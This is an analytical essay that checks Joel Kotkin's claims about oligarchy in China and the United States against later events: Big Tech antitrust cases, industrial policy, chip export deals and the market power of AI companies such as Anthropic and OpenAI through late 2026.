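| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | The very rich, but only as long as party officials allow it | The very rich |
| Who controls speech | Party officials | Technology companies, under pressure from progressive activists and academics |
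| What big companies serve | National strength | Profit, wherever in the world they can make it |
| Living standards | Wages up almost fivefold since 2006 | A shrinking middle class |

In the interview he called the first of these "the only difference" between the two systems, but it is a very large one. An American billionaire who falls out with the president can hire lawyers, fund the other party or buy a newspaper, while a Chinese billionaire who falls out with Xi has no independent court to turn to and no other party to fund.

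The wage figure is roughly right. China's official average urban wage, excluding private firms, rose from about 21,000 yuan a year in 2006 to about 97,000 in 2020, slightly more than tripling after inflation. In *Our Neo-Feudal Future*, Kotkin (2021) cites Pew data showing that the American middle class fell from 61 percent of the population in 1971 to about 50 percent. He leaves out that, in Pew's figures, more of this decline came from growth in the upper-income group than in the lower-income group. Even by his own numbers, the two countries were moving in opposite directions. He partly explains this by blaming globalization for moving middle-class jobs from America to China and India. That account of trade is coherent, but a country with gains like China's is an odd model for a theory of stagnation.

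A harder problem for Kotkin's argument is that widespread home ownership evidently doesn't guarantee democracy. He warns in *Our Neo-Feudal Future* that the fall of the yeomanry threatens representative democracy, but in China a large class of property owners grew up under one-party rule and has mostly supported it. In *China*, the economist David Yang (2024) cites survey evidence that nearly 90 percent of urban residents owned property in 2015, a higher rate than in most countries. Such surveys may miss migrants, and owners strictly hold long leases because the state owns the land. Owners have a reason to want stability, since it protects the value of their homes, though Yang notes that there is no direct evidence of this effect in China. Kotkin also writes that most upper-middle-class Chinese defend the authoritarian state because it helps them.

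The Chinese bargain shows signs of weakening. Yang reports that most people surveyed between 2004 and 2014 believed that hard work was rewarded. By 2023, respondents were much less likely to think so and more likely to blame the system for a lack of opportunities. This fits Kotkin's 2022 remark that mobility in China was starting to fade.

### Beijing turns on its technology companies

Kotkin expected Biden's presidency to bring "an almost Chinalike 'harmony'" between government and the largest companies. By the time he wrote this, relations between the two were worsening in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly accused Chinese financial regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". The authorities halted the public share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, days before it was due. It would have been the largest in history at the time. Kotkin notes that the regime restrains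 and even imprisons businesspeople who seem too independent, but he does not mention Ant.

Yang lists sudden crackdowns on digital finance in 2020, gaming and private tutoring in 2021, and ride-sharing in 2022. He attributes the damage to a problem every autocracy has, that a ruler who can seize a company cannot convincingly promise not to. China had partly solved this by giving officials and entrepreneurs a shared interest in growth. Companies that help keep the regime in power have a further protection. Local unrest leads Chinese police to buy more facial recognition technology, which then reduces unrest, so its makers can expect the government to leave them alone. The crackdowns weakened the promise for other companies, and investors became more reluctant to commit money.

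Pearson and colleagues describe a similar break. From the late 1990s to the late 2000s, the interests of the state, local officials and companies roughly matched because all of them wanted growth. Since then, the party has put its own security first, which has brought it into conflict with some of the largest private companies. Kotkin's picture of a comfortable partnership therefore fits China in the 2000s better than in 2021.

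His contrast over who holds power also needs some qualification. Although the party can bring down any one tycoon, Pearson and colleagues stress that the party-state depends on business for jobs, investment and technology, and that companies can capture parts of policy. Plans to tax residential property have repeatedly failed, partly because developers and local officials would lose money. Small and medium-sized businesses have felt much less of the party's new control than large ones.

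The United States and China did converge in one way that Kotkin's essay leaves out. As Chinese companies became harder to tell apart from the state, the United States and other rich countries began screening investment more strictly and adopting industrial policies of their own. Pearson and colleagues attribute this to fear of China rather than admiration for it.

### The antitrust record

In 2021, Kotkin predicted that Biden would "wink and nod" while Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google "acquire or crush competitors".

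Kotkin was wrong about Biden's intentions. In June 2021 Biden made Lina Khan, a prominent critic of Amazon, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. His administration continued two cases from Trump's first term, against Google over search and against Facebook (now Meta), and brought new ones against Google over advertising technology (January 2023), Amazon (September 2023) and Apple (March 2024). By the time Biden left office, the government was suing four of Kotkin's five companies for monopolization.

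Kotkin was more accurate about acquisitions, though not for the reason he gave. Amazon bought the film studio MGM in 2022 without a challenge. The FTC tried to stop Meta from buying the virtual-reality company Within, and Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision Blizzard for $69 billion, but judges refused to block either deal.

The monopoly cases have had mixed results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. A year later he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026. In April 2025 another judge found that Google had also illegally monopolized parts of the advertising technology market. The judge in the Amazon case set the trial for February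 2027.

The Meta case bears most directly on Kotkin's views, since he told the Hoover Institution that Facebook should never have been allowed to buy Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC argued the same and asked for a breakup. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC, finding that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it now competed with YouTube and TikTok. Competition from TikTok, which grew under a Chinese parent company, therefore helped defeat the breakup that Kotkin wanted. The FTC appealed.

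The Google and Alibaba cases show how different the two systems remained. American and Chinese regulators acted against leading technology companies in their own countries within about two months of each other, partly over exclusive deals. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and waited almost four years for a ruling. China's regulator opened its investigation of Alibaba that December and fined it about $2.8 billion in April 2021, and Alibaba publicly accepted the penalty. The American process was slow and may yet achieve little, but Google could fight the government in court at every stage.

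### Kotkin's remedies

Kotkin wants the government to break up the largest technology and finance companies, or at least restrain their acquisitions, or else regulate them much like utilities. He also wants guarantees of free speech and more local autonomy. When the Hoover Institution interviewer asked whether a breakup was possible, Kotkin was less sure of the method and said it was above his pay grade, but he rejected the argument that America needs its giants to compete with China.

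To win, Kotkin proposes an alliance between conservatives who care about markets, family and free speech and people on the left, including parts of organized labor, who distrust great wealth. The antitrust cases suggest that this is realistic, at least on competition policy. Trump's officials sued Google and Facebook in 2020, Biden's continued both cases, and Trump's took them up again in 2025. Kotkin was more worried about the partners themselves, and said in the interview that both the right and the left were becoming more autocratic.

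Utility regulation is the most awkward of his proposals. Requiring platforms to carry all lawful speech, as a telephone company carries all calls, would stop them from removing opinions they dislike. But it would also give a government agency lasting authority over the main channels of public debate, which a hostile administration could use to demand favors. Goldsmith counted conservative proposals like this as one sign that government involvement in online speech would grow, and he suspected that their backers wanted platforms to monitor speech in the "right" way.

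## Competition with China and the power of AI companies, 2022–2026

In the spring of 2022 Kotkin also argued that Americans should not copy China because it was in trouble. He wrote *Red Dusk* (2022) for the Claremont Institute's publication The American Mind, in reply to a talk by the writer David Goldman on the Chinese challenge. Kotkin agreed with Goldman about the threat but was more optimistic about America. He described China as an aging, class-ridden society with slowing growth and a property market near collapse.

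### An aging rival

His best evidence is demographic. The number of Chinese aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2011, and he cites projections that it will fall 23 percent by 2050. By then China would have 60 million fewer children under 15 and nearly 190 million more people aged 65 and over. He also thinks people can rely less on family for support, since 15 percent now live alone.

Kotkin argues that the Communist Party's claim to rule depends on rising living standards, and that the great reduction in poverty is already "in the rear-view mirror". Many of the eight million graduates of 2017 could earn no more than factory workers straight out of high school. Officials of the nominally Marxist party were cracking down on Marxist student groups that sided with workers.

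Much of this has held up. China's population began to shrink in 2022 and kept shrinking afterward. The property crisis had already started when Kotkin called it "looming"; the giant developer Evergrande had defaulted the previous December. His claim that China's Gini coefficient has tripled since 1978 is doubtful. The coefficient is now around 0.47, so it would have to have been near 0.16 in 1978. Economists estimate about that level for Chinese cities alone at that time, but closer to 0.3 for the whole country.

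But an aging population weakens a country over decades, and China can do a lot in the meantime. Kotkin himself noted that China already had a strong lead in e-commerce and mobile payments.

In the Hoover Institution interview that May, he listed America's advantages as its own energy, a younger population (provided some immigration continues), a constitution that protects investors and a long history of new businesses. People at Mercedes had told him they had to be careful in China because they had "no rights" there, and the government could demand a patent at any time. He worried that America was wasting its strengths, for instance by closing natural gas plants while China built coal plants.

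Kotkin had mixed views on immigration. In *Red Dusk* he called America's 2.5 million Chinese immigrants part of the country's "secret sauce", but in the interview he described Silicon Valley's workforce as mostly "imported, indentured servants from Asia". These descriptions are compatible, since immigrants can be both valuable and badly treated. He was also unsure about new businesses. When he reported on the Valley in the 1980s, every founder wanted to build a big company, but now some create startups just to sell them to an oligarch.

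### Neither imitation nor free trade

Kotkin opposes copying China because he thinks America would be bad at it. "We can never beat the mandarins in tyrannical control," he wrote. He grants that central direction can achieve remarkable things, citing Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China, but thinks conformity eventually limits all such systems.

Kotkin is equally critical of unrestricted trade. He says trade with China has eliminated an estimated 3.4 million American jobs since 2001, while retailers, Wall Street and technology companies profited. He singles out Apple for a $275 billion deal with China and for its reported plan to buy Chinese chips. Apple shelved the chip plan that October, after Washington tightened export controls. In *Western Greed Fuels China's Domination*, he blames politicians of both parties for their business ties to Beijing. He told the Hoover Institution that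 if a country uses slave labor and shuts out American goods, "you have to put restrictions on them".

Kotkin's alternative is national industrial policy. In *Foreign Threats Demand a Muscular Domestic Response* (2022), published a month before *Red Dusk*, he called the rivalry with China and Russia "a primarily economic war". He wanted the government to build up energy, manufacturing and the military, as Alexander Hamilton, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt had. *Red Dusk* adds that the government should do this without "massive corporatist privileges or state-run companies".

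Kotkin rejected Trump's tariffs as a 19th-century strategy that had failed, but his figures don't support that claim. He wrote that imports from China had risen over 30 percent since January 2018 and that the goods deficit was $419 billion "last year". According to the Census Bureau, that was the deficit in 2018. By 2021 it was about $355 billion, and imports were close to their 2017 level. A better argument against the tariffs is that some of the trade had moved to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico.

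In the interview, Kotkin also responded to former defense and intelligence officials who argued against breaking up the big technology companies because America needed them against China. He said most of these officials belonged to organizations that were "paid for". He thought they were really arguing that, since China relies on a few dominant companies under central control, "we have to create our own authoritarian system".

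It is reasonable to be suspicious of the officials because of who pays them, but they may still be right. A company with huge profits can afford research that a small one can't, which matters more in AI than in most industries. Kotkin's better reply is that dominant companies hold back the startups on which America's advantage depends. The AI companies' record since 2022, discussed below, partly supports both sides.

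### From Beijing to the machine

Between 2022 and 2026, Kotkin came to worry less about China and more about technology. In March 2022 he named China and Russia as America's "primary adversaries". In March 2026, in *When the AI Revolution is Over, Trades May Be the Only Jobs Left*, he wrote that the biggest long-range danger to the remaining liberal democracies came from technology that could help humanity but also threatened to replace it, not from Trump, Xi, Putin or Iran's rulers.

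The change was gradual. Kotkin published *Artificial Intelligence is the Crack Cocaine of the Digital Age* in July 2023, and he and his Chapman University colleague Marshall Toplansky followed with the longer *AI and the Future of Society and Economy* in July 2025. They argued that AI mainly amplifies the existing digital economy. It relies on "mass observation" of people, which favors companies that already hold the data, and it costs so much that only the best-financed companies can compete. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominated cloud computing, and the large technology companies had raised their share of undersea cable traffic from under 10 percent to about two-thirds over a decade. Kotkin and Toplansky concluded that new AI companies would probably become "satrapies" of the old ones, a term for provinces that governors ran for the Persian king. They listed China's Tencent, Baidu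 and Alibaba alongside Google and Meta as dominant companies, but did not discuss the Communist Party's power over the Chinese ones.

Kotkin's estimate of China's strength rose too, at least in industry. Writing about the war in Ukraine, he said that China was using cheap Russian and Iranian oil to build "the world's most formidable industrial economy". In *Goodbye, Information Age* (May 2026), he ranked China second in importance only to the United States because it was using its industrial wealth to pursue technological supremacy. He could still believe that China was aging badly, but "dusk" no longer described his view well.

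Kotkin was also inconsistent about the oligarchs. In UnHerd on May 25, 2026, he welcomed the planned share sale of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, as a "good case for the continued technological supremacy of the US". He noted that America launched more orbital rockets than the rest of the world combined. Semafor made a similar argument that June, reporting that Musk had almost 10,000 satellites while China had a few hundred.

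A week later Kotkin's website carried his Telegraph column *The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God*. He warned that AI would make people less intelligent and leave them with no economic role except as consumers, and he sympathized with a public that favored regulation by 20 to one. The column is compatible with the UnHerd article if software is the problem and making physical things is the solution, which is roughly what he argues in *Goodbye, Information Age*. But SpaceX had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, that February, and in the UnHerd article Kotkin looked forward to AI data centers in space.

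### The dinner and the barons

Kotkin compared the two countries' rulers and companies most directly in *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future*, published in spiked on October 10, 2026. He begins with a private dinner attended by Xi, Trump and the heads of large technology companies. Kotkin thinks "the real powers" there were the people who control a handful of companies, and that the press was wrong to describe the dinner as oligarchs paying their respects to political power.

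He writes that these companies have far more power than Trump or any government except China's. By his figures, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are each worth more than the economy of Brazil, Canada, Italy, Mexico or Russia. He says they also dominate the flow of information and much of Hollywood, and have an unprecedented hold on the young.

Kotkin compares AI companies' relations with politicians to those between King John of England and the barons who forced him to accept limits on his power in Magna Carta, at Runnymede in 1215. He does not expect a new Magna Carta. He says a "clearly cowed" Trump has asked only for light supervision of AI, which suits companies that fear a strong president. New AI companies may join the elite, but many are "largely owned" by the older giants. Kotkin expects those giants to stay on top when the stock bubble bursts because their income is already guaranteed.

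Some of Kotkin's evidence is old. He says that an *MIT Technology Review* article on Big Tech's ownership of AI appeared "recently", but it dates from December 2023. He also quotes an estimate that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which PricewaterhouseCoopers published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

The comparison of companies with countries is also misleading. A company's market value is what investors will pay for a claim on all its future profits, while a country's gross domestic product is what it produces in one year. Neither figure shows who can give orders to whom. Italy can tax Apple, fine it and ban its products, while Apple has no such powers over Italy. Size also can't explain why Kotkin exempts China, because in May he had written that the companies founded by seven of the world's eight richest people were together worth more than China's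 GDP. The party's control over business must be what sets China apart in his account.

A better measure of a company's power is whether a government can do without it. In a scholarly forum on technology oligarchs, Atal, Schindler and colleagues trace the oligarchs' power to their control over critical infrastructure. By this measure, SpaceX is a strong example for Kotkin's argument, since the Pentagon increasingly depends on its satellites.

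### Who gives the orders

Whether technology executives resemble the barons at Runnymede depends on what happens when they disagree with the government. The barons had an army and had just taken London, while the executives have lawyers, money and products that the government wants.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency then asked them to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies replied on December 5, 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to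 keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

This is decent evidence for Kotkin's argument. Two private companies held knowledge that the country's main codebreaking agency wanted to contain, and they decided in public how far to cooperate. But the agency had asked rather than ordered, the companies had gone to the government first, and they may have agreed to more in private.

A Chinese company had much less freedom in a similar case. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, software used around the world, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

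In Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*, Dalibor Rohac of the American Enterprise Institute describes how the Trump administration reversed its policy on selling advanced chips to China. In April 2025 it banned Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there on national-security grounds. By August it had agreed to allow sales if Nvidia and its rival AMD handed over 15 percent of their revenue from China. In December it cleared a much more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a 25 percent share. Beijing then blocked the deal, having found a domestic alternative.

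This is hard to reconcile with Kotkin's account of a cowed president, since Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world. It does fit his view that China differs, because Beijing could turn away a product that Washington had finally agreed to allow into the country. His medieval comparison could also be applied differently. One of the barons' main complaints was that King John kept demanding arbitrary payments, and a president who charges for export licenses by private bargain looks more like John before Runnymede than after it.

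### State capitalism in Washington

Rohac fears that America will develop its own state capitalism, in which access to markets, licenses and capital depends on political favor. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had not yet paid into shares. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's only rare-earth mine. By April 2026 the government had made 15 such deals worth $20.9 billion. Rohac accepts that there can be good security reasons for them but doubts that a government can regulate a company fairly while owning a tenth of it.

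Rohac ends by warning of "state capitalism with U.S. characteristics". Kotkin used almost the same slogan in 2021, but he feared that companies would capture the state, while Rohac worries at least as much that the state will capture companies.

Kotkin wanted industrial policy without corporatist privileges, but he did not explain how to keep the first from leading to the second. Intel is a clear example of the problem. In the 2022 interview, he cited Intel's $20 billion investment in Columbus, Ohio, as a sign of American revival. Intel later delayed the factory until at least 2030, and the government, which had subsidized the company, became one of its owners.

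Other writers who examine the same closeness agree more with Kotkin. Rapley (2025), writing in UnHerd, describes Trump's administration as a state run by business owners for their own benefit. He thinks Beijing does better at keeping capitalism competitive. Provincial governments support many competing companies (China has over 100 carmakers), and the party curbs any owner who grows too powerful. Alpert (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, sees American executives copying the Chinese partnership between companies and the state. He compares the lavish praise that Nvidia's chief executive gave Trump to the deference Chinese technology leaders show Beijing.

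Both sides are probably right about different things. The president is strong when a company needs a license or a contract from him, and he can act without Congress. Companies are in a stronger position when restraining them would require a new law. As of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had passed. In the October essay, Kotkin also returns to a complication he had raised in 2021. He quotes Jim Wunderman, a former head of the Bay Area Council, as saying that technology chiefs go along with their workers' politics because they "fear their employees", which suggests that the chiefs' hold on power is not very firm.

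### A lead of months

China is not far behind in AI, though it should be if authoritarian control held back its technology as much as Kotkin suggested in 2022. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

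The size of the gap depends on what one measures. Raschka used general benchmark scores, while Epoch AI, a research group, put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity that October. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the technology writer Dan Wang says American labs are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and have about seven times as much computing capacity.

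Wang's account supports Kotkin on one point, since many Chinese researchers move to America for better pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. But the American companies' lead of a few months, with seven times the computing capacity, is weak evidence that free societies innovate better. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage. The evidence so far doesn't support that either, because the American companies are still ahead.

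Good free models also weaken Kotkin's picture of a world that depends on a few American companies. A business in Brazil that dislikes OpenAI's terms can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good. The business still needs chips or rented computers to run the model, and the large, older tech companies are much harder to avoid when getting either.

### Newcomers and the crash

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best test of Kotkin's claim that new AI companies will end up as satrapies. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It went public on November 19, 2026, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By Kotkin's yardstick, the five-year-old company was worth nearly as much as Mexico produces in a year.

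Anthropic did grow with the tech giants' money. Amazon had committed $8 billion to it by late 2024, and The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14 percent, without voting rights or a board seat. Later investments changed those shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its reorganization in October 2025. These stakes are large, but it is an exaggeration to say that the giants "largely owned" either company.

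Anthropic's need for computing power is better evidence of dependence, because a company can control its own board and still pay enormous rent to the owners of the computers it uses. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and blamed a third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

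The same commitments give reason to doubt Kotkin's forecast about a crash. If AI companies can't pay for all that computing, the cloud companies that supply it will lose revenue they are counting on. The cloud companies are also borrowing to build, and Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest of them were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Still, Google and Apple could probably survive a crash that ruined younger companies, because they have income from advertising and phones respectively.

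The dot-com crash of 2000 only partly supports Kotkin's forecast. Microsoft and Amazon survived it, but the telephone giant WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and Google, founded in 1998, grew into one of the oligarchs he now writes about. Rapley expects something similar this time, with a crash giving inventive startups more room. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above their offer price, so neither forecast has been tested yet.
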